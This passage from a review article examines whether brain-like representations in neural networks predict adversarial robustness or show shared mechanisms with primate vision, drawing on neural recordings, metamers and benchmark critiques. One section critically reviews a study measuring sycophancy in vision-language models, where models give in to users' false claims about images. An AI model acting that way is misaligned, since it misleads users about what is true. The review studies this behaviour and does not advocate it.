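| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% (not significant) |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% (not significant) |

The largest neural figure, 9.4%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. A network's average neural score is therefore a weak predictor of its performance under attack, and has almost no predictive value at the largest of the three budgets.

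Even these figures may overstate the link, because a network can't be more accurate under attack than it is on clean images. The robustness score under a very weak attack therefore partly measures accuracy on clean images, which is also one of the engineering benchmarks. This probably explains why the engineering average did best, and why its advantage disappeared as the attacks grew stronger. Accuracy on clean images could inflate the neural figure as well, since Yamins and colleagues found that better classifiers also tend to predict IT better.

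Averages can hide useful individual benchmarks, so Hoak and colleagues also correlated each benchmark separately with accuracy under attack. In the 118-network version, the benchmarks that correlated strongly and positively with it included V1 and V2 responses to images of natural textures, and tests that combine one object's shape with another's texture and measure how often the network classifies by shape. In the 144-network version, similarity to V4 and IT was the best neural predictor at the small and medium attack budgets, and the V2 texture benchmark was the best at the largest. Several behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness at the two larger budgets.

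Among the neural benchmarks, those based on fMRI typically had the most negative relationship with robustness. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that similarity in general is protective, because Shao and colleagues made networks more robust by training them on fMRI responses. A training signal may help even when the corresponding score is a poor way to rank finished networks.

The correlations described as "strong" are strong only relative to the others. The colour scale on the later version's chart of individual correlations runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variance. The 105 benchmarks and three budgets give 315 correlations, of which about 16 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance if none were real. Hoak and colleagues describe no correction for this. The earlier version also reports that neural correlations became more stable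 and more positive as attacks grew stronger, and that engineering correlations depended heavily on the task. The later version reports the reverse, but it uses a rank correlation instead of the ordinary one, and a different set of networks.

The 2025 version concludes that a preference for texture over shape is associated with robustness, although the shape tests it cites give higher scores to networks that prefer shape. The later version gives a more consistent account, in which robust networks' responses to textures are more similar to those of the visual cortex, but the networks rely on shape to name objects.

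Hoak and colleagues plotted the networks so that those with similar benchmark scores lay close together. Vulnerable networks were widely scattered, but robust ones formed a tight cluster. They conclude that specific kinds of similarity lead to robustness. However, the collection includes adversarially trained networks. If these make up most of the cluster, their similar training would explain why they lie close together.

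### What a correlation can mean

Similarity to the brain might make networks robust, in which case raising similarity by any means should raise robustness. Alternatively, adversarial training might make networks robust and happen to make them more brain-like. Or a third factor, such as a preference for lower spatial frequencies, might cause both.

There is good evidence that adversarial training makes networks more similar to biological vision. Kong, Margalit and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two standard designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022). They fitted a linear map from each network's activations to the responses of 166 V1 neurons in two macaques, and corrected the scores for the neurons' unreliability. The adversarially trained version predicted V1 responses better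 in both designs (*p* < 0.01), and the result held for a wide range of training budgets. The two versions of each network shared a design and neither was trained on neural data, so the adversarial training very likely caused the improvement.

The effect seems to extend to some neurons in V2. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) compares networks on recordings from 103 V2 neurons. For the quarter of these neurons that behave most like V1 cells, a network adversarially trained under the L2 norm was one of the two best predictors and outperformed a hand-built model of V1. The V2 texture benchmark, which was the best neural predictor of robustness to Hoak and colleagues' strongest attack, appears to use the same recordings. Adversarial training could therefore account for much of the correlation between that benchmark and robustness.

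Kong and colleagues also examined 40 networks together, 14 of which had been through some form of robustness training. Accuracy under attack and V1 predictivity had a correlation of 0.77, which agrees with the 2020 result and is far higher than anything in the larger survey. But a correlation like this can arise entirely from the difference between two groups. Let *p* be the share of networks with robustness training, and suppose that those networks score *d* standard deviations higher than the others on both measures, with no relationship at all inside either group. The overall correlation is then

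$$r=\frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1+p(1-p)d^2}$$

With 14 networks out of 40 and a gap of four standard deviations, this gives a correlation of 0.78. If only one network in 20 had robustness training, the same gap would give 0.43. The gap is invented, but the example shows that the correlation depends heavily on which networks the researchers include. This may be one reason why the two studies disagree. They also used different attacks, and Kong and colleagues looked only at V1, whereas the neural average in the survey covers several areas. Calculating the correlation for only the 26 networks without robustness training would show whether similarity still predicts robustness when none of the networks were trained to resist attacks.

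Frequency preference can be checked more directly with the figures that Kong and colleagues give. They showed each network gratings of different frequencies, found the frequency each unit preferred, and scored how closely the distribution matched that of macaque V1 cells. Ordinary networks had too many units that preferred very fine patterns, and robust networks had fewer. The frequency score had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy under attack and 0.66 with V1 predictivity. If frequency preference were the whole explanation, networks with the same frequency score should show no remaining link between V1 predictivity and robustness. The standard formula for that remaining link is

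$$r_{AV\cdot F}=\frac{r_{AV}-r_{AF}\,r_{VF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AF}^2)(1-r_{VF}^2)}}=\frac{0.772-0.544\times0.663}{\sqrt{(1-0.544^2)(1-0.663^2)}}\approx0.65$$

where *A* is accuracy under attack, *V* is V1 predictivity and *F* is the frequency score. Removing the part that frequency preference can explain lowers the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.65. The score is an imperfect measure, and a better one might explain more. Still, this agrees with the experiments by Shao and colleagues, in which training networks to prefer low frequencies brought little robustness.

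The decay of the variance predicts robustness even less well. Its exponent had a correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy under attack, and this result depended on which regression method Kong and colleagues used to pick the layer. Imposing the brain's exponent did make the digit classifiers of Nassar and colleagues more robust, so a property can improve robustness when an experimenter imposes it even if it doesn't separate robust networks from fragile ones.

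These explanations can all be partly true. Adversarial training raises similarity to V1, so similarity and robustness would be positively correlated even if similarity did not improve robustness. Evidence that similarity itself helps has to come from experiments that raise it directly and use good controls, such as the comparisons between real and shuffled recordings.

### How robust the neurons themselves are

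Copying the brain should make a network robust only if the copied responses are robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested the robustness of neurons in monkey IT by attacking them with adversarial images.

An attacker can't compute gradients through a living brain, so the researchers used a network as a stand-in. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a linear map from one of its layers to 21 recording sites in IT. For each site, they ran projected gradient descent on this model to find small changes to an image that should raise or lower the site's response as much as possible. They then showed the original and altered images to a monkey with implanted electrodes, retrained the model on the responses and designed new perturbations for the next day. After six days, the model had been trained on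 about 100,000 samples. The smallest perturbations changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much on the last day as on the second.

Guo and colleagues define the sensitivity of site *i* as

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\epsilon}\left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

A site's sensitivity is the largest change in its response that an attack within the budget can cause, averaged over images and divided by σᵢ, the normal spread of the site's responses to different clean images. If a site's responses usually vary by 20 spikes per second and an attack moves them by 30, its sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by σᵢ allows neurons to be compared with artificial units, whose activations have arbitrary scales.

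In an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks shifted the activations of units in the layer before the classifier by more than ten times their normal spread. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, as expected if primate vision is robust, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The IT sites' true sensitivity is at least as high as measured, because the attacks on them came from an imperfect model and a better model could only find stronger perturbations.

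A perturbation with an L2 size of 2.5 raised one site's normally weak response to dog pictures to the level of its preferred categories. Across 17 sites, the average size needed was 4.0. A perturbation of 4.0 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each colour value by about 2.6 steps out of 255. At a size of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories.

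People could hardly see the smallest perturbations. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images in quick succession and asked whether the two were identical. When the perturbation had a size of 1, which is smaller than the change from turning one pixel from black to white, people were right 51% of the time, and chance was 50%. They were right for 97.4% of the obviously different pairs, so they were paying attention.

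The study recorded from only 21 sites, using two electrode arrays in what appears to be a single monkey. But every site was vulnerable, and small perturbations worked on most of the images tested.

Fragile neurons don't necessarily mean fragile perception, because the brain can combine many neurons to recognise an object. Suppose that the most effective perturbation of a given size moves any one neuron by one standard deviation, and that each neuron has a different and unrelated most effective perturbation. An attacker who wants to move the average of *N* neurons has to divide the budget among them, and the average then moves by at most

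$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\ \text{standard deviations}$$

For 100 neurons, the average moves by 0.1 standard deviations. If the average differs by 0.5 standard deviations between pictures of dogs and pictures of chairs, a decision boundary halfway between them is 0.25 away, and the attack fails even though it could fool any single neuron. If all the neurons shared the same most effective perturbation, the average would move by a full standard deviation and the attack would succeed. Artificial networks also combine many units, and attackers still fool them, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately, so their results don't show which case applies to IT.

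They suggest that some unknown mechanism in IT, or in an area that reads from it, corrects the errors. Alternatively, they suggest, primate recognition may be less robust than people assume. Earlier experiments that tried to fool humans or monkeys used much larger, often clearly visible perturbations. Nobody had searched for small ones using repeated feedback from behaviour, as this experiment did using feedback from neurons.

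Either way, the result limits how much robustness a network could gain by copying single IT neurons. An ordinary network could gain a lot, because its units are about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, but an adversarially trained network already matches them, at least for perturbations of this kind. If primate perception is more robust than its individual neurons, the extra robustness comes from how the brain combines their responses, and a regulariser that matches each neuron's responses might miss it.

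To choose a stand-in network for their attacks, Guo and colleagues compared layers of ResNet-50s trained with different adversarial budgets against separate recordings from IT. The same layer of the same adversarially trained network scored best on CKA, linear predictivity, and a test of how well perturbations made for the network transferred to the neurons. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve the match to IT as well as to V1.

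### Sycophancy in vision-language models

In an April 2026 preprint, *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues extended the idea to a very different kind of attack. They asked whether vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words, resist sycophancy better when their vision is more brain-like. A model is sycophantic if it abandons what the image shows to agree with the user.

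They tested 12 openly available models with between 256 million and 10 billion parameters. To measure neural similarity, they used ridge regression to predict fMRI responses from the part of each model that processes images. The scans came from eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Shao and colleagues had also used. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model 6,400 false claims about pictures, for instance that a clearly visible dog was absent. If the model disagreed, they pressed it once more.

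Models that better predicted early visual cortex, mainly V1 to V3, gave in less often (correlation −0.44, 95% confidence interval −0.74 to −0.03). Correlations were weaker for five other groups of visual areas, and the correlation for visual cortex as a whole was −0.26, which was not significant.

The evidence for the main result is weak. A permutation test that counted only correlations in the predicted direction gave *p* = 0.071, and a conventional two-sided test on the 12 models gives about 0.15. Shah and colleagues emphasise that the correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out, ranging from −0.33 to −0.53, and put the chance of this below one in a thousand if there were no real relationship. That calculation assumes the 12 results are independent, but any two share ten models, so they will nearly always have the same sign.

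The strongest result, a correlation of −0.60 for claims that a visible object is absent, had *p* = 0.040. It came from one of 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim, and correcting for that many tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0017.

The researchers argue that if general differences in model quality explained the correlation, it would appear in every region, not just early visual cortex. But with 12 models, the confidence intervals for the regions overlap widely. When they compared the four most resistant models with the other eight, the largest differences in similarity were in scene-selective areas and a broad group of processing streams, but no difference was significant.

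Every claim was false, so a model that always disagrees would get a perfect sycophancy score without using the picture. Adding true claims would expose this. Three models agreed with exactly 80.7% of the claims on the first turn, which may mean that they agreed largely by default.

Language training probably matters much more than brain-like vision. SmolVLM-500M and SmolVLM-256M, two models from the same family, use the same type of image encoder and have fairly similar scores for early visual cortex (0.350 and 0.329), but the larger model gave in to 3.7% of the claims and the smaller to 98.6%. Qwen2-VL-2B, which had the highest early visual score, gave in to 73.1%.

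This is one small correlational study, and resisting a user's false claim is a different ability from resisting altered pixels. To test their idea properly, Shah and colleagues propose training an image encoder to match early visual cortex and then measuring sycophancy again. As with the image classifiers, the experiment would need a control with a shuffled target to show that any improvement came from the brain data.

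## Whether high similarity shows a shared mechanism

A high neural similarity score is weak evidence for mechanistic correspondence, the stronger claim that a network reaches its outputs using the same features and computations as the brain. Very different computations can produce similar responses to a limited set of images, so a network could score highly, and even be robust, without seeing the way a brain does.

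### What a shared mechanism would require

Suppose a neuron takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and responds only when both are on. One circuit could do this by multiplying the inputs, and another by passing on the smaller one. If each input is either 0 or 1, the two circuits give the same output for all four combinations, so any similarity measure would give them a perfect score. They differ only when both inputs are between 0 and 1. For example, when both are 0.5, the first circuit gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.5.

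More test inputs would separate these two circuits, but no number of inputs would separate the multiplier from a circuit that uses the identity

$$xy=\tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$$

This circuit squares the sum and the difference of its inputs and subtracts one square from the other. To tell it apart from the multiplier, one has to interfere with its parts. Silencing the part that computes (*x* − *y*)², which the multiplier lacks, changes the circuit's response to inputs of 1 and 0 from 0 to 0.25.

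Similar responses alone do not show that a network and the brain share a mechanism. The network's stages should also contain the same features as the corresponding brain areas, and the network should ignore the same changes to an image that the brain ignores, even in images unlike those used to measure the similarity. Interfering with part of the network should have the same effects as interfering with the corresponding part of the brain. The network does not have to copy every synapse, so anyone who claims a shared mechanism has to state the level of detail at which it is shared.

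A similarity score usually compares one layer with one brain area over a few hundred or a few thousand images. Höfling and colleagues point out that there are many more ways to match a brain poorly than to match it closely, so a middling score rules out few possibilities. They add that natural images have strong statistical regularities, and that any system adapted to them may develop similar general-purpose features. Even pixel similarity, which involves no visual processing, correlated strongly with the target from mouse V1.

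### Networks that tie

If similarity scores tracked mechanism, networks with very different designs should get different scores. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine classifiers with fMRI responses from IT in 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million weights. Depending on the network, the correct ImageNet label was missing from its five best guesses for 4.9% to 20.9% of images.

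The researchers used RSA but also adjusted how much each of a network's features counted. They reduced each layer to 100 principal components and weighted these to reproduce the human similarities as closely as possible. They then weighted the layers in the same way. They fitted all the weights on one set of people and pictures and tested them on another. The table shows the average share of the explainable variance the networks accounted for.

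| | Not fitted within layers | Fitted within layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 19% | 48% |

After training and fitting, the difference between any two of the nine networks was statistically equivalent to the variation between people. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks had differed by more than people do, so fitting removed many of the differences. The scores of three networks were indistinguishable from the lower end of the noise ceiling. Neither depth nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted a network's score.

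Storrs and colleagues conclude that what the networks share, a deep series of filters that each cover a small part of the image, matters more than how they differ. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the remaining differences. With 62 pictures and noisy scans, the noise ceiling was a squared rank correlation of only 0.16. The score separated trained networks from untrained ones, but it could not show which of the nine designs was closest to the brain's.

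Höfling and colleagues found the same problem with 47 newer networks and 19 visual regions. They counted a network as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval, which they estimated by resampling the ten people scanned. In most regions, several networks tied for best. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, scored highest overall. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of scenes scored nearly as high.

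The best networks already predict a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain does, as measured by linear predictivity, so a further rise in that score can hardly mean that the networks have become more like a human brain.

### Relations between brain areas

Höfling and colleagues therefore added a second test. Each visual area has a characteristic relationship to all the others. V1, for example, should resemble V2 more than it resembles an area that handles motion. To measure this, they took one person's responses in area *r* and scored their similarity to each of the *N* areas in another person's brain:

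$$\alpha_r=\left[M(\phi^r,\psi^1),\,M(\phi^r,\psi^2),\,\dots,\,M(\phi^r,\psi^N)\right]$$

Here φʳ is the first person's activity in area *r*, ψ¹ to ψᴺ are the second person's activity in each area, and *M* is a similarity measure such as RSA. The resulting scores are the area's alignment pattern. Replacing φʳ with a network layer's activations gives the layer's alignment pattern, which Höfling and colleagues then correlated with the brain's.

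Suppose V1 in one brain has a similarity score of 1.0 with V1 in another brain, and scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 with three other areas there. One network layer scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 against the same four areas, and a second layer scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Both layers score 0.8 for V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But the first layer's pattern of scores has a correlation of 0.99 with the brain's, and the second layer's has a correlation of −0.67. The second layer matches all four areas about equally well, while V1 matches some much better than others.

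In the real data, alignment patterns were highly consistent between people and differed between areas. For 6 of the 19 areas, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections measured in scans of 1,065 other people. No network agreed with human brains as closely as human brains agreed with each other. Networks that had tied on ordinary scores differed sharply on this test, and requiring a good result on both tests greatly reduced the number of candidates for most areas. This requirement ruled out the V-JEPA networks for most areas, even though they had the best ordinary scores.

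The use of a linear readout helps explain this result, because the readout can predict V1 from a layer's simple features and higher areas from its complex ones. A layer with a large mixture of both is therefore useful for predicting brain activity, but it is a poor model of V1, whose neurons should not predict higher areas so well. Passing the test would still not establish a shared mechanism, because the alignment pattern is also built from similarity scores on a fixed set of videos.

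### Which parts of a response a network predicts

A single score can also hide differences within one area. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) treat an area's response to a picture as a pattern of activity across its voxels and ask which patterns a network's predictions can reproduce. They call the result a recovery profile.

They begin with the brain alone. They split repeated showings of the same pictures into two random halves, predict one half from the other, and note which patterns the prediction uses. Noise differs between the halves, so patterns that come up in split after split mostly reflect the pictures. Each pattern *uⱼ* gets a weight *ωⱼ*, which is larger the more consistently it appears. The researchers then predict the same area from another source, which can be a network or a different person's brain. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular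 unit patterns that span everything this prediction can produce, the profile is

$$c_j=\lVert Q^{T}u_j\rVert^2,\qquad P_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j}$$

The coverage *cⱼ* is 1 if the prediction can fully produce pattern *j* and 0 if it can't produce any of it. *P*ₖ is the weighted average coverage of the *k* most reproducible patterns. For example, if the first two patterns have weights of 0.9 and 0.6 and coverages of 1 and 0.2, *P*₁ is 1 and *P*₂ is 0.68.

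Nakamura and colleagues studied areas V1 to V4 using 515 photographs and eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. When the source was another person's brain, the profile fell only from 0.96 for the first pattern to 0.87 for the first ten. The table gives results for some of the networks. Prediction accuracy is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, and the last column is a network's average profile divided by that of a typical human brain.

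| Network | Prediction accuracy | Average profile | Relative to another brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.258 | 0.498 | 0.553 |
| ResNet-50, random weights | 0.226 | 0.582 | 0.647 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.296 | 0.776 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.312 | 0.811 | 0.902 |
| SigLIP, trained on pictures and text | 0.320 | 0.835 | 0.929 |

Random networks usually had lower profiles than trained ones, even when they predicted equally well. The researchers found 29 cases in which the trained and random versions of a network differed in accuracy by at most 0.01 for the same area. In 23 of these, the profiles differed by more than is usual between two human brains of similar accuracy, and in 21 of those 23 the trained version had the higher profile. Of the two random networks in the table, VGG-16 predicts better but has the lower profile, so the two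 measures can disagree.

Of four ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the adversarially trained one had the highest profile, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial training brings networks closer to V1. But this is only one network, and it also had the highest prediction accuracy of the four, so its advantage was already visible in the ordinary score. SigLIP, which was not adversarially trained, did even better.

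A noise ceiling can't reveal such differences because it is one number for the whole response. If one pattern carries 80% of the reproducible variance in an area and a second carries 20%, a network that predicts half of each pattern explains 50% of the variance. So does a network that predicts 62.5% of the first and none of the second. If a human brain also explains 50%, both networks are at the ceiling, although one of them misses the second pattern entirely.

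Nakamura and colleagues caution that a high profile shows that a prediction can produce the right patterns, not that it produces them at the right times, and that it applies only to the part of the network that the fit selected. The profile can also depend on the images, as when a random transformer had a low profile on natural photographs but did well on a set of synthetic images. The method is more useful for rejecting a network than for establishing that its mechanism is the brain's.

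### Agreement on individual decisions

A network could also match features of the brain's responses that are unrelated to recognising objects. Qian and colleagues exclude such features by using decision variable correlation (DVC), which compares only the part of the activity that separates one category from another.

For two categories, such as chairs and tables, they find the direction in each system's activity that best separates them. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable. A clear example of a chair lies far to one side, and a low stool might lie near the middle. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two systems' responses to image *i*, and *w*_A and *w*_B are the two directions, then

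$$\mathrm{DVC}=\mathrm{corr}_i\left(w_A\cdot a_i,\;w_B\cdot b_i\right)$$

The correlation is calculated within one category at a time, then averaged over every category in every pair. If categories were pooled, any two systems that could tell chairs from tables would correlate strongly, whatever evidence they used.

Noise lowers this correlation, so Qian and colleagues apply their split-half correction, with decision variables computed from each half of the neurons or units.

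The recordings came from two macaques that passively viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, with 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each animal.

| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
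| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Among the 43 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and DVC. Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another but did not make them more similar to the monkeys.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that adversarial training improves the match to V1 and IT. However, DVC compares only the evidence for a category, so a network can become better at predicting neurons in general without becoming more similar in this respect. The choice of layer may also matter. Qian and colleagues used each network's penultimate layer, and an earlier layer might have agreed better with the monkeys. Storrs and colleagues found that trained networks matched human IT best about half to three-quarters of the way through, and that most matched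 it much less well near the output.

The reference value of 0.57 also comes from a single pair of animals, to whom the difference between a chair and a table may not have mattered. Still, the large gap between 0.57 and 0.29 suggests that most networks with good similarity scores differ from the monkeys' neurons in which images are easy or hard to classify.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

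All these tests use images chosen without regard to the network. A more demanding test uses the network to design images that should reveal any difference between it and the brain. These images can distinguish mechanisms that respond alike to ordinary photographs.

Model metamers are different images that produce nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. For example, if a stage adds two pixels, the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are metamers because both sum to 1, and every later stage produces the same output for both. If the network's mechanism matches human vision, people should at least see the same kind of object in two images that are metamers.

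Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations for a natural photograph, then used gradient descent to change the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. They accepted the result only if the two sets of activations were far more similar than those of unrelated photographs and the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the images into 16 categories.

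The first tests used five standard networks, three of which had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting neural responses. People recognised metamers from the networks' early stages well, but their accuracy fell at later stages and came close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as reliably as the original photographs. Five networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result, as did networks trained without labels.

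Changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier to recognise, but late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images in every network tested. Other networks often failed to recognise the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some image differences for reasons specific to that network, in addition to those it must ignore to do the task. Neither a network's scores on the usual brain benchmarks nor its vulnerability to adversarial images predicted how recognisable its metamers were.

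Some images look like noise to people, but a network's late stage cannot distinguish them from a dog. They are strong evidence against a full mechanistic correspondence, because if that stage worked like the part of the brain that supports human recognition, the images should look like a dog to people too. Animals never encounter such images, so it is reasonable to test a tool that predicts responses to photographs only on natural images. That limit is less reasonable when the claim is about mechanism, because the same computation should give the same result on any image.

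### Images that drive neurons

Researchers can also use a network to design images that make real neurons respond strongly. They fit the network to a neuron's responses, change an image by gradient ascent to raise the predicted response, and show the result to the animal. *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019) named this method the "inception loop". Guo and colleagues used a similar loop for their attacks on monkey IT, and their altered pictures made the recorded sites respond more strongly than pictures from each site's preferred categories did.

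Designed images are a harder test than more photographs, because they can lie well outside the data used to fit the network. A network that had only learned which photographs go with which responses would probably fail. But the researchers retrained their network on each day's results, so its success partly reflects what it learned from those neurons.

A network can also predict which images will most excite a neuron without sharing the neuron's mechanism. In the example of the two circuits, inputs of 1 and 1 most excite both the multiplier and the circuit that passes on the smaller value, so someone who assumed the wrong circuit would still drive the neuron perfectly. Success at finding images that drive a neuron shows that a network has captured much of what excites it, while metamers test whether the network ignores the right things. Networks have done much better at driving neurons than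 on tests with metamers.

### Prediction and explanation

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally against prediction benchmarks. According to the paper, the claim that networks are the best models of vision rests mainly on three findings: networks classify photographs more accurately than other models, best predict which images people get wrong, and best predict brain responses. The paper objects that the datasets behind these findings don't isolate the features responsible for a good prediction.

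In photographs, many features occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's shape and a network uses only texture. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8 across the test images, the network can explain 64% of the variance in the neuron's response without representing shape at all. Testing on more photographs of the same kind won't reveal this difference. An experiment that varies shape and texture independently will, because the network's predictions will fail. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* therefore calls for models that explain the results of experiments in which researchers change one variable at a time to test a hypothesis, instead of models that compete to make the best predictions.

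*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) restates the argument with an example. A network and people learn to classify objects made of several parts, and the network appears to do as well as people. The experimenter then rearranges the parts, for instance by moving the top part to the bottom. People change their answer but the network does not, because it had learned which parts were present, which was enough for the training images, while people had learned how the parts were related. The piece also quotes the critics' view that peer review encourages researchers to look for similarities between networks and people and to play down differences.

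Predictions of human errors have a related weakness. Researchers often measure agreement between two observers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Qian and colleagues show that if the observers' accuracies differ by *d*, kappa cannot exceed (1 − *d*)²/(1 + *d*²). With a difference of 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.45. A network can therefore seem to become more human-like because its accuracy moves closer to that of people.

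*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues with replies from other researchers, who disagreed about the remedy. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology, arguing that researchers can use them to study the whole range of processes behind cognition and still test individual phenomena. The reply *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) largely accepts the diagnosis by Bowers and colleagues. It reports that human and network strategies are diverging as networks become larger and more accurate, but argues that different data and learning methods could fix this.

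Bowers and colleagues make a strong case that a high prediction score does not establish a shared mechanism. The success of the pixel target supports them, since a simple feature of the photographs could replace what had looked like information from the brain. Their argument is weaker as a reason to abandon networks. The experiment with rearranged parts was informative because the network it used made a definite prediction that turned out to be wrong.

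### Passive viewing

Most benchmarks also use recordings from people or animals that are only looking at pictures. Everyday vision usually serves a purpose, and having a task may change what the visual cortex does.

In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from IT in two macaques while the animals passively viewed 1,320 images, and again while they had to identify the objects in them. Both recordings covered 155 reliable sites in one animal and 109 in the other. The researchers measured how well 38 networks predicted the responses.

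The networks did worse on the recordings made during the task, although the researchers had expected them to do better because they had learned to recognise objects. The drop was much larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. The later responses probably depend more on recurrent processing, in which signals return to the same area or to earlier ones, and most standard classifiers pass signals only forwards. Yamins and colleagues' 2014 comparison did not cover this later period, because it counted spikes only up to 170 milliseconds.

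The responses recorded during the task also predicted the monkeys' accuracy on individual images better than the passive responses did. The networks' activations predicted behaviour better after the researchers transformed them in the way the task had changed IT responses. This suggests that the networks lack part of the mechanism of recognition, and that passive recordings make this harder to see.

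The results come from a conference abstract that doesn't give the sizes of the drops. The abstract also reports a drop when IT responses were used to predict the networks, but the accompanying statistic (*p* = 0.577) does not support one. Fide and colleagues call the differences between the two conditions modest. They defend large passive datasets as a good record of the first, forward sweep of activity through IT, and want to supplement them with tasks.

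### The case for similarity benchmarks

A benchmark score can be useful without proving a shared mechanism. A low score on good data is strong evidence against a model, and benchmarks have ruled out many models. Untrained networks did much worse than trained ones in the experiment by Storrs and colleagues. Höfling and colleagues tested 47 networks, and the 26 that had learned various tasks from indoor scenes consistently did worse than the others. The original 2014 result was also a prediction that could easily have failed.

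Ties between networks can also be informative. If nine different designs predict IT equally well, their differences may not matter at the researcher's chosen level of description. A theory that human vision uses a deep series of local, nonlinear filters could be correct even if the brain has no exact counterpart to a ResNet. Alignment patterns, recovery profiles and DVC are also similarity measures, so the failures found with them are arguably a reason to improve benchmarks rather than stop using them.

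The most ambitious argument that high similarity shows a shared mechanism is the contravariance principle, which Höfling and colleagues trace to work by Cao and Yamins. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so two systems that both do a hard task well have probably found similar solutions. Similarity scores should therefore rise as networks improve. If the principle is right, a high score is much better evidence of a shared mechanism when the network also performs a hard task very well.

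The principle fitted the early results, when better classifiers predicted IT better, but it fits recent ones less well. Höfling and colleagues cite *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) for a breakdown of the trend, and DVC falls as ImageNet accuracy rises. The adversarially trained networks are especially hard to reconcile with the principle. They solve a harder task than ordinary classifiers and became more similar to one another, as the principle predicts, although their similar training may also explain this. But they did not become more similar to the monkeys. A defender can still argue that resisting tiny pixel changes is not the kind of difficulty that shaped primate vision, and that networks facing the right demands would converge on the brain's solution. Testing that argument would require specifying those demands in advance and showing that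 networks trained to meet them pass the tests that current networks fail.
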